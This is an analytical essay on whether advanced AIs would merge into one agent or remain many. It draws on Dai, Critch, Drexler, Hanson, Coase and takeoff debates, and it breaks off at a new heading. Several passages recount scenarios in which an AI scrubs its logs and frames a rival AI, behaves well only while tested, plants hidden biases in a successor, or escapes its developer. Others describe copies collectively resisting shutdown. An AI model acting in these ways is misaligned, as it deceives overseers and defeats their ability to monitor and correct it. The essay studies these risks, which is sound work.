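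But this assumes the verification works. Suppose each AI worries that the successor will secretly serve only the other one, leaving it with nothing. After 20 years, each has 2,200 units if they trade and split the gains equally, or 2,350 if they merge honestly. An AI that puts the chance of betrayal above about 6.4% (150 ÷ 2,350) should prefer to trade. With these numbers, a longer horizon never raises this threshold above 8.3%, because a betrayed AI also loses more.

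The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the gain from merging is small compared with what each AI already has. In such cases, Dai's argument holds only if verification uses few resources and is very reliable.

### What the successor would maximise

Dai's weighted average has the same form as a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem applies to a group under these conditions:

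- Each member maximises expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
- The group as a whole also maximises the expected value of some utility function.
- All members assign the same probabilities to events.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group, and if every member is indifferent, the group is too.

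The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, apart from a constant that affects no decision:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

None of the weights is negative. The mathematician Andrew Critch gives a short geometric argument for a closely related result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Two parties are choosing a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The machine can also choose between two policies at random, so every point on the line between two available points is available too. The available points therefore form a shape without dents.

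A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would help one party without hurting the other. On a graph of the two parties' expected utilities, such a policy lies on the upper right edge of the set of achievable points, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the parties' relative weights, and the policy maximises the weighted sum of their utilities.

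Two months after his first message, Dai found cases in which this kind of merger fails. In one example from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), an AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and otherwise gets nothing. Another AI wants 60% staples. They can't both succeed, but both would fail if they fought a destructive war or each took half the universe.

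Suppose a successor would have a 95% chance of succeeding if it made paperclips and a 94% chance if it made staples. If it gives equal weight to the two goals, it will always make paperclips. The staple AI can predict this and will refuse to merge.

They could solve this by tossing a coin before they build the successor, giving each a chance of about 47%. Critch's setup allows this, because the machine can generate a random number at the start and follow it from then on. The weighted sum still applies if the AIs choose weights that make the two goals tie exactly. But the formula then scores paperclips and staples equally, so the AIs also have to agree on the coin.

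### When the agents disagree about the facts

In Dai's other case, two AIs with different beliefs find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs $1. Both AIs value the contents at 3 units and the dollar at 2. Each is 90% confident in its own guess at the combination, but their guesses differ. Separately, each would try its guess, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance. It would try neither, because 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, and the original AIs would refuse to create it.

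According to Critch's main result, a merged agent should instead use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party's goals. Over time, it should also give more weight to the goals of whichever party has better predicted the agent's observations.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob reverses these probabilities. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

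A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. With equal weights, it would cut the cake in half whatever the colour, because half each is worth 20 and a whole cake for one person is worth only 15. Under Critch's rule, each weight changes in proportion to the probability that the party gave to what the robot observed:

new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations | actions)

If both weights start at 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. They are 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 27, compared with 20 for sharing, so the robot gives it to her. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and Harsanyi's formula applies. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later paper with the same theorem, notes that earlier work on machines with several objectives had not considered owners with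 different beliefs.

The weights can change a great deal. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day for ten days, Alice and Bob treat the days as independent, and nine of the ten cakes look red. Alice's weight would then be 9⁸, or about 43 million, times Bob's. Both agreed to this rule because both expected to win. But Bob would now have a strong reason to take his resources back, so the agreement lasts only if he is unable to do so.

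Critch proves that such a machine behaves exactly like one ordinary agent that is unsure which of two hypotheses is true, even though its goals appear to change with the evidence. Under one hypothesis, the world works as Alice believes and her goals are the right ones to pursue, and under the other, the same is true of Bob. This partly answers Dai's worry that merged AIs might have to be irrational by the standards of ordinary decision theory.

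Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Bandwidth could matter here, because AIs that share their evidence would probably have fewer disagreements to bet on.

### AIs without explicit utility functions

Dai wrote about merging again in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should worry less about future robots' values than about whether the robots obey the law. He reasoned that if robots use the same laws among themselves as they use with people, people could keep their property and retire comfortably. Dai replied that AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so Hanson's plan would probably fail.

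Dai also saw a problem for AI safety. A corrigible AI, which lets people shut it down or change it, seems unable to merge with one that is not corrigible, since the successor would have to be one or the other. If merging makes AIs much more competitive, the safer AI would be at a disadvantage.

All of this assumes that AIs have goals they can combine. Jonathan Paulson questioned this in a 2023 forum post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* He thought it increasingly plausible that AIs will not have explicit utility functions, in which case planning to merge their utility functions makes little more sense than planning to merge those of two people. He also doubted that AIs could learn each other's intentions by reading source code, which he compared to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. The comparison fits language models, whose weights are billions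 of unlabeled numbers.

Dai replied that AIs that repeatedly improve themselves would probably end up with an explicit statement of their values, since this would protect them against manipulation and accidental changes and make coordination easier. He added that even without utility functions, AIs could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. He suggested that the nearest human equivalent might be having and raising children together. He thought AIs with simple values, such as maximising paperclips, would find it easier both to make their values explicit and to agree on a successor, and he considered this bad news.

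The second reply is better because it doesn't require AIs to become a different kind of system. But they would need to be able to build an AI that reliably has the values they choose, which is the problem human developers are trying to solve. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues released in April 2025, accepts this. In it, an American and a Chinese AI jointly design a successor to replace them both. *AI 2027* describes this as impossible today but easy once alignment is solved, because a method that can align an AI with a company's specification can also align it with a treaty. If so, goal merging would become possible only after a major technical advance, and faster communication would not bring it about.

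### Dividing the gains

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal, as Critch points out, although nobody would expect two countries to agree to it. The units of utility are also arbitrary. If one AI doubles every number in its utility function, it will make the same choices, but its utility will count twice as much in an unadjusted sum.

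In the numerical example, merging produces 300 more units than trading over 20 years. Any division of those 300 units leaves both AIs better off than trading, so each has an incentive to hold out for more. Critch notes that a party may exaggerate how well it could do without a deal, or misreport its beliefs so that it seems to have more at stake in the machine's decisions. Each AI might also spend resources on weapons just to improve its bargaining position.

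Stefan Torges, who works on preventing conflict between AI systems, considers such conflict a distinct source of existential risk. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges argues that bargaining between AIs could fail catastrophically even if developers have aligned each one, and that developers can't safely leave the problem to the AIs.

One reply is that war wastes resources, so some agreement must be better for both sides. If two AIs agree on who would probably win and how much the war would waste, they can avoid fighting and divide what they save. This is a good argument when both sides have the same information. But an AI with a secret weapon may be unable to prove the weapon exists without showing the other side how to defend against it.

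Even a successful bargain might not be fair. In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs divide the universe beyond Earth. A Chinese AI gets 50%, an AI that escaped from an American company gets 25%, and an AI that serves the United States and its allies gets 25%. The first two would probably lose a war, but they demand more than their strength justifies because the third wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. The scenario is fiction, but its reasoning is sound, because an agent that cares more about avoiding conflict has a weaker bargaining position.

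### Checking the successor

Under Dai's proposal, neither side has to trust an existing AI, because both can watch the successor being built from scratch. However, if the successor is a neural network, the more skilled designer might be able to insert a hidden bias without the other noticing. The AIs could test a copy in various situations, but Paulson argues that a convincing test environment is as hard for AIs to build as it is for people. A sufficiently intelligent AI might recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

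In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US government orders two AIs to test each other for hidden goals, and gives each the other's memory and logs. One correctly concludes that the other is hostile. But the hostile AI has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to its accuser's most suspicious actions. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. An AI might therefore discover the truth about another but be unable to prove it to anyone else, which would be a serious problem for the trusted third party Dai had in mind.

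*AI 2027* proposes to limit the damage from cheating by replacing the original AIs in stages. Suppose the two sides have equal amounts of computing hardware and one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete. It would have only 70% of its own hardware to fight the 30% that already runs the successor and all of the other side's hardware, a ratio of 70 to 130. Either side could hide a few data centres, but as the replacement went on, the successor would control most of the hardware and could search for them.

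Staged replacement discourages either side from backing out, and increasingly so as the process continues. It does not prevent the successor from secretly favouring one side, and if the successor does, each further stage weakens the cheated side.

Hardware could also slow integration. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the three AIs want their successor to run on chips that cannot run anything else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and inspectors guard the rest. Even at the end, the AIs are only fairly sure that the successor has the goals they intended. The original AIs also survive and take separate shares of space, so the successor is more like a court enforcing a contract between them than a merger of the three.

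### Copies of one model

Copies of one model may not need any of this. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, from June 2019, Dai described a simpler way for AI to reduce coordination costs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) Many industries favour large companies, because a large company can spread its fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies tend to stop growing eventually. If all the workers were copies of an AGI that faithfully served the chief executive, nearly all the costs of conflicting values would disappear.

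Copies of an AGI can share goals without having a utility function, as long as they all serve the same person. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy. He thought some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI to outcompete the rest.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines such a company in more detail in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he wrote with help from two economics researchers. He is only 25% sure it is roughly right. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. An AI version of Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which could review every change to the company's code and answer every customer. Google could also train one excellent engineer and run a million copies, or copy an entire team that had worked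 well together.

Patel also expects the copies to send each other internal states and combine what they learn, so the company he describes depends partly on bandwidth. But the benefits of shared goals don't depend on it, because copies that could exchange only text would still have no reason to hide bad news from their manager or compete for promotion.

| Cost in a company of people | In a company of copies |
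|---|---|
| Finding and training skilled staff | Mostly gone, since one training run serves every copy |
| Staff who pursue their own interests | Gone if the copies keep the same goals |
| Checking that staff are honest | Small, on the same condition |
| Telling each worker what the others know | Remains, although text between AIs is fast |
| Correcting mistakes | Remains, and many copies may make the same mistake |
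| Finding out whether a plan works | Remains, since it requires customers or another outside test |
| Owners' control over managers | Remains, and could become harder |

According to the economist Ronald Coase, companies exist because some work is cheaper to organise internally than to buy on the market. Companies should therefore grow as their internal costs fall. Patel expects much larger companies for this reason, but not necessarily a single one. He draws on the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that internal planning needs some outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. A company that took over the whole economy would lose that measure. Copying could also remove conflicts inside a company but worsen its conflict with shareholders. Patel thinks shareholders would find it harder to control AI managers who know everything about the company, while the shareholders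 know no more than they do now.

If copies do act together, there could be few agents even when an enormous number of systems are running. In an interview with Rodriguez in September 2025, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counted this as basically ten minds, which would make almost every important decision. Similarly, employees of the fictional company in *AI 2027* come to use a model's name to mean all 300,000 of its copies.

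### Whether copies stay alike

Kokotajlo's count is right only if copies with the same weights pursue the same goals. But *AI 2027* describes large organisations made of copies of an earlier model as not very effective, even though the copies are identical. In a later model, individual copies don't mind being shut down, because it happens to them all the time, but the group as a whole tries to preserve itself.

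Paulson doubts that cooperation with a near-copy is easy. A commenter asked him to imagine billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, working on servers around the world, who decide that they should be in charge. Paulson answered that they would not decide anything collectively. He said most would end up working for some group of people, probably their creators or the people they worked with most closely.

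Another commenter replied that AIs might use a decision theory that makes cooperation easier. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Two exact copies in the same position will make the same choice, so each can reason that if it cooperates, the other will too.

This works for copies in the same position, but most copies in an economy would have different instructions, like the two copies of Llama buying and selling a house. Dai's company avoids this problem because all the copies serve one person. Copies that serve a million different customers would be one agent only if they had a shared goal that they put above their customers' wishes.

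Experience could also lead copies that start with the same instructions to develop different values. People are genetically very similar and still disagree about values, partly because they have lived different lives. A company could prevent its copies from diverging by regularly deleting them and starting again from the original. But a copy that has spent a year with one customer has learned things the original doesn't know, and the company would lose that knowledge unless it could transfer it without also transferring any change in values.

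## The view that AIs will remain many separate agents

If a company lets its copies of an AI learn from different customers, the copies will become specialists that can trade with one another. Some writers therefore expect high-bandwidth communication to produce a society of AIs. Bandwidth makes it easier for systems to merge, but it also removes some of the reasons for merging. An AI that can get a legal opinion from another AI in a second has little need to learn law itself or to merge with the AI that knows it.

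### AI as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this view at book length. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task for a client. One service might translate, another design circuits, and another predict whether people would approve of a plan. Some services develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything, including AI research, even if no single system in it could.

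Drexler expects AI systems to share what they learn far more freely than people do. Developers can pool the experience of many systems, train a model on all of it and distribute the result as a download. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks easy copying will help AIs fuse, but Drexler thinks it lets developers supply a system whenever a task comes up, so they don't need one that exists continuously and pursues its own goals.

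Drexler also rejects the common assumption that a group of very capable rational agents must act as one agent. The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. He points out that these conditions can be very easy to meet. A system that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices, and neither can a translation service, however much it knows about the world.

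Consistent members also don't guarantee a consistent group. Suppose three AIs vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function fits these results, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that the group maximises some utility function.

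Drexler's most basic objection to modelling AI services as a single agent is that clients can approach them separately. A client can ask one service for a plan and then pay its competitor to find the flaws. He adds that many services could be fixed functions, which can't negotiate with each other and so can't adapt their behaviour to collude. This is reassuring about a translator, but less so about agents that remember past dealings and exchange messages. Drexler accepts that someone could assemble services into a single powerful agent, or that competition could produce one by accident.

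After GPT-4's release, he acknowledged that one language model could do many different jobs, which weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complex to build. He also thought people would probably build such agents. But in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his essays, he still calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and notes that systems with many components have become dominant. He imagines large projects running as they do in human institutions, with rival systems proposing and criticising plans, people choosing among the plans, and specialised systems carrying out tasks with fixed budgets.

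One reader objected that people will pay for an AI that can go out and earn money for them. This is a good reason to expect agents but a poor reason to expect only one, because a million owners would have a million competing agents. Another reader argued that in a conflict, a system that tracks the whole situation will react faster than a group of separate services. Faster connections would reduce that difference in speed, although they might also make the services behave more like one system.

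### Agents assembled from separate parts

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, inspired partly by Drexler, applies similar reasoning to the inside of an agent. It distinguishes four things an agent needs. Someone making tea has a goal (tea), knowledge of the situation (where the kettle is), the ability to plan (go downstairs first) and the ability to act (hands and legs). People have all four in one body, but they often borrow some of them from elsewhere. A patient gets a diagnosis and a plan from a doctor and carries out the treatment at home. The executor of a will plans and acts to fulfil the goals of someone who has died. A map application plans a route to a destination that the driver has chosen.

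AI could make this kind of separation much more common. A separate planner must receive the client's goals and a description of the situation before it can help. Higher bandwidth makes this transfer faster, which could encourage people to build agents out of separate parts. Millions of clients with different goals might then use a single planner, sharing much of their machinery while still competing, just as rival taxi companies can use the same maps.

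It isn't clear whether anyone can build a powerful general planner that has no goals of its own. People can work out how to break into a house without wanting to, so planning can be separated from wanting to some extent. But training might give a planner goals that its developers didn't intend. If everyone used the same planner, it could bias all their plans towards those goals, and the apparent society of AIs would then have one very influential agent at its centre.

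### Intelligence as a social process

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social group, and they think the idea of a single enormous mind rests on a misunderstanding of where intelligence comes from. Primate intelligence increased with group size, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing made it possible to run institutions that no member fully understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy. Evans et al. expect AI to grow in the same way, "like a city", with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents.

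Some of their evidence comes from inside individual models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text often resembles a discussion in which several people question and correct each other. The researchers strengthened this pattern in experiments and concluded that it helps explain why these models do better on hard problems. The pattern also became more common without being taught directly, when training rewarded only correct answers.

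These results suggest that disagreement helps with reasoning, but they don't show that the disagreeing voices are separate agents. All the voices in DeepSeek-R1 use the same weights, have access to the same text and contribute to one answer. The same applies to another of the paper's examples, in which an agent copies itself, gives each copy part of a problem and then combines their results. The copies may argue, but they work on one task for one purpose, so they are close to a unified agent with temporary parts.

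Evans and colleagues make a better argument about institutions. A courtroom works because the judge, the lawyers and the jury have distinct roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues want something similar for AI, such as a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring software. An audit is worth little if the auditor and the company are the same agent. This gives people a strong reason to keep some AIs separate, but it doesn't show that the AIs would stay separate if people stopped trying.

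### Law in place of shared goals

Separate agents with different goals need some way to avoid fighting. Robin Hanson, who debated the speed of takeoff with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks law can provide it. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He expects that they would look for work, cheap goods, people they already like, and protection from theft and violence, and that few would choose based on how a country's people answer surveys about their values.

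Hanson grants that other people's values matter a little. For example, newcomers who enjoy the same hiking trails as current residents will crowd them, while newcomers who enjoy the same food will give local shops a reason to stock it. But he thinks peace and productivity matter much more. Until AIs are vastly more capable than people, he would want them to be as capable as possible, provided they obey the law. Once they are far ahead, people would be like retirees, who have few skills to sell and mainly need others to respect their property.

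Dai replied that AIs that can merge would not need law among themselves. Even if they never merge, retirees are in a weak position. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a partial defence of Hanson, begins with the idea that a powerful AI appears to gain by taking someone's property if the property's value to the AI, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the owner might produce with it. For example, if a piece of land is worth 100 units to the AI, stealing it costs 5 and the owner would produce 10 with it, the AI gains by stealing it.

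Retired people would produce little by the standards of advanced AI, so their safety would depend on deterring theft. Shared law could do this, because an AI that seized a person's land would give other AIs reason to worry about their own. But the AIs could also agree on a law that protects only AIs, much as human societies have often secured property for some members and denied it to others. Law can also keep agents separate only while none of them is strong enough to ignore it. One of Hanson's readers made a related point, that good laws must include effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power.

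### Why one company doesn't do everything

Patel's prediction of much larger companies relies on Coase's theory in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Markets can coordinate production through prices, but dealing with outsiders has costs, which economists now call transaction costs. Buyers and sellers have to negotiate a contract for each exchange, and a long-term contract can't specify everything the buyer will turn out to need. Hiring an employee solves this problem because the employee agrees to follow the employer's directions, within limits, and the employer can decide the details later.

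Coase suggested two reasons why one big company doesn't produce everything, even though companies save money. As a company grows, each additional activity becomes harder to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. The company stops growing when organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it from someone else.

Ronald Coase expected the telephone to make companies larger, because it made distant operations easier to manage. But he added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of managing work inside a company and the cost of dealing with outsiders. If the telephone reduced the cost of dealing with outsiders by more, companies would shrink.

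Millidge made the same observation about minds in his July 2026 essay. High bandwidth makes it easier for one mind to hire another, and also easier to coordinate the parts of a larger mind. He notes that with modern communications, companies and states have grown far larger, and the economy has not broken up into tiny companies.

Bandwidth alone can't determine the size of an agent. Suppose an economy has 1,000 tasks, and arranging for an outsider to do one costs $100 on top of the work itself. Organising the first task internally costs $2, the second costs $4, and each further task costs $2 more than the last. The 50th task costs $100 to organise, so each company stops at 50 tasks and the economy has 20 companies. Faster communication could make companies larger by lowering the cost of organising tasks internally, or smaller by lowering the cost of arranging for outsiders to do them.

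| Effect of faster communication | Cost of using an outsider | Added internal cost with each task | Tasks per company | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $100 | $2.00 | 50 | 20 |
| Both costs fall by 50% | $50 | $1.00 | 50 | 20 |
| Outside cost falls by 80%, internal by 50% | $20 | $1.00 | 20 | 50 |
| Outside cost falls by 50%, internal by 80% | $50 | $0.40 | 125 | 8 |
| Outside cost falls by 50%, internal by 97.5% | $50 | $0.05 | 1,000 | 1 |

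A 97.5% fall in internal costs produces a single company only because outside costs fall by less. If both fell by 97.5%, there would still be 20 companies.

AI could plausibly reduce transaction costs more than internal costs, or the reverse. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, agents that search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf could dramatically reduce transaction costs. But Dai's company of identical copies and Patel's automated firm would have far lower internal costs than any company of people. Both effects could occur together, and the result would probably be large agents made of copies that trade with each other at low cost.

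Bandwidth would also affect some transaction costs much more than others. Millidge lists finding a suitable contractor, explaining a job that is hard to define, protecting secrets, changing the plan halfway through and checking the result. A faster connection helps a great deal with explaining the job but does little to reassure a client that a contractor with different interests will keep a secret.

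### Specialists in a self-sufficient whole

Millidge thinks this process could produce something hard to classify. Early humans had to survive with very little outside help, so they evolved to each have a fairly complete set of abilities. Language then let people rely on one another, but it is slow. Millidge compares it to a country's only port, which lets out one ship a day. AI systems with fast connections would have something closer to modern container shipping, and could specialise much further.

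Millidge also expects most minds to do less original thinking. A civilisation accumulates answers, and reusing an answer usually takes less effort than working it out again. He pictures solved problems as the inside of a sphere and new ones as its surface. As the sphere expands, its volume grows faster than its surface, so a growing share of mental work would be finding and adapting existing answers.

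Millidge concludes that each mind would therefore become less self-sufficient, like a liver cell in a body, though the system as a whole could manage very well. He suggests that with low enough transaction costs, a dense network of companies would behave so much like one giant company that it would make sense to call it a single agent.

He presents this as speculation and assumes from the start that fast connections between minds are common and that merging is possible. He also describes what might prevent merging. Communication might have limits, AIs might want independence, or every successful type of mind might have weaknesses that other types could exploit. He doubts that a desire for independence would survive competition in the long run, or that such advanced minds would keep serious weaknesses.

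The argument is convincing about interdependence but much less convincing about agency. A bakery depends completely on flour, but its owner still wants to pay the mill less. Two petrol stations on the same street may change their prices within minutes of each other, but each owner would still take all the other's customers if possible. The world economy is already self-sufficient, since it has nobody to trade with, but it has no goal that its members would make sacrifices for. Liver cells are unlike the members of an economy because their interests coincide with the body's.

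### Local knowledge and whether it can move

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave a different reason to expect many decision-makers. Much of the knowledge an economy uses is local and temporary, such as which truck has spare room today or which machine is idle. A central planner would have to work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek concluded that the people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions.

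This is partly an argument about bandwidth, so AI could weaken it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can turn much local knowledge into data or model weights that a company can copy. A shopkeeper may once have been the only person who knew that a certain customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from its sales records. No human manager could absorb all this information even if it arrived, but they expect AI to remove that obstacle too.

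Their model applies to a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Owning a café gives a manager more reason to work at improving it, because she can still run it if her relationship with headquarters breaks down. Central ownership has a different benefit, since headquarters can coordinate the cafés. The model represents these effects with two numbers:

- λ (lambda) is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters controls both cafés.
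- α (alpha) is the fraction of her effort's value that she could obtain with her own café and no headquarters.

The three parties divide the gains by the Shapley value. To calculate it, imagine them arriving in random order and pay each one the average of what its arrival adds. A manager arrives before headquarters half the time, so what she can achieve alone has a weight of 1/2. She arrives after headquarters but before the other manager one time in six, which gives that case a weight of 1/6. In the remaining third of cases she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference. If v is the value of her extra effort when she works with headquarters and one café, central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

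λv/6 > v/6 + αv/2

which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager could get 20% of the value on her own, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

When managers can't pass on their local knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning a second café without the manager who understands it. Central ownership then has no coordination benefit, so the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek would expect. Central ownership regains that benefit when AI makes the knowledge transferable.

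For a chain of N similar cafés whose headquarters can process information from only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 6 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

The important quantity is the ratio of N to K. AI would help headquarters process more, but AI in each café could also create more information and decisions to process. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines may multiply the number of unforeseen situations, in which case someone on site may still need the authority to act. They also note that headquarters' knowledge could become transferable, which might let a café do without headquarters. They still expect businesses to centralise where their parts depend heavily on each other.

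Their evidence is mostly about older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%, while the share of spending at retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from over half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Many things besides computers contributed, including private equity firms buying up small businesses. This shift is reasonable evidence that better information technology can produce fewer and larger decision-makers, but the four largest retailers still compete with one another.

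### How to tell an economy from a single agent

According to Coase, a firm differs from a market because it allocates resources by direction instead of prices. An observer could therefore check whether AIs move computing power and data because someone pays for them or because a central procedure assigns them. This would be useful but inconclusive evidence of whether the AIs are separate agents, because a company can charge its own departments for computing time, and rivals sometimes share resources without payment.

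Drexler's point about clients suggests another test of whether two AIs are separate agents. A customer could ask them for competing offers, or ask one to point out the other's mistakes. They are probably separate if they really undercut and criticise each other, but they may be one agent if they only pretend to.

Suppose a warehouse AI could change its schedule at a cost of 10 units to itself and save a delivery AI 30. In an efficient economy, the delivery AI would pay it between 10 and 30 units to make the change. If both AIs were parts of a single agent, the warehouse AI would make the change without payment. Millidge's two outcomes are so hard to tell apart because the schedule changes in both. Observing what an AI does when it can't be paid would reveal more than observing the schedule alone.

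Suppose the change requires permanently deleting the warehouse AI, and there is no earlier contract and no owner or successor to compensate. An AI that was a separate trader would refuse, but one that was part of a unified agent would accept if the whole agent gained enough, much as a skin cell dies for the body. This test works only on an AI that otherwise tries to gain things for itself. A translation service would also accept deletion, but only because it has no goal that deletion would frustrate.

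## Whether integration would be sudden or gradual during takeoff

AIs that trade as separate agents one year could merge into one agent by the next. How much warning people would get is part of an older debate about takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

People in this debate often conflate several questions. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, separates the speed of progress from its continuity. Continuous progress comes in small steps, but it can still be fast if the steps follow each other quickly. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* adds the question of whether a single project ends up far ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects one project to jump ahead suddenly and win. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects neither a sudden jump nor a single winner. Daniel Kokotajlo has described scenarios with a single winner but no jump.

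Kokotajlo's combination is plausible because the same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same rate. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable, even though the lead is still six months and neither company has made a sudden jump in capability.

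### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described three forms that a far superhuman system could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any person or organisation that exists today.
- A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is also vastly smarter.

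A collective does best on work that its members can divide up and check separately, such as designing the parts of a rocket. Extra members help less with a problem that one mind has to consider all at once. Bostrom thought people could strengthen a collective by adding members, improving them or organising them better. He also thought a collective whose members grew more and more closely integrated might eventually become a single large mind, which could then be a quality superintelligence.

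Bostrom treats integration as a matter of degree, and as one way that many ordinary minds could become one extraordinary mind. But takeoff doesn't have to involve integration. It could instead come from a single AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, which is already one agent.

### The 2008 debate

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2008, Yudkowsky expected feedback from self-improvement to put one system ahead of all others. People have improved their tools and methods for thousands of years, but the brains they used to do it have stayed much the same. An AI that rewrote its own program could use each improved version to look for the next improvement.

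Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. With k at 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. With k at 1.001, they become about 22 billion. Fermi's team added uranium and graphite in layers, so k rose gradually, but the chain reaction went from dying out to growing exponentially once k passed 1.

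The comparison illustrates how a gradual cause can have a sudden effect, but it isn't evidence that AI research has a k above 1, since each improvement might make the next one harder to find. If Yudkowsky was right, though, the winning AI would have little reason to merge with others because it could soon do without them. One agent would end up dominant, and high-bandwidth communication between AIs would have contributed little to that outcome.

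Hanson answered in "Shared AI Wins" on 6 December 2008. He agreed that AIs have enormous difficulty communicating with each other, and argued that this is why reducing the difficulty would be valuable. Groups of AIs that can share what they have would then be more likely to make new advances than an AI working alone. He had in mind systems such as ems, computer emulations of human brains that would all have the same basic design.

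This argument's strength depends on how much of one project's progress another can use. Suppose 20 projects each make 5 improvements a month, and each can use half of the improvements the other 19 make. Each then gains 5 + 0.5 × 95 = 52.5 improvements a month, and an isolated project would have to be more than ten times as productive as any of them to keep up. If only 2% of the improvements transfer, each project gains 6.9 a month, and an isolated project that makes 7 stays ahead.

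Ideas have spread widely since 2008. Most leading language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. But the companies that build the strongest models keep the weights secret, so much of the progress stays inside those companies. The projects Hanson describes could also share discoveries for years and still compete. His argument supports a gradual pooling of knowledge in which each project keeps its own goals and makes its own decisions.

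### A takeoff by many AIs together

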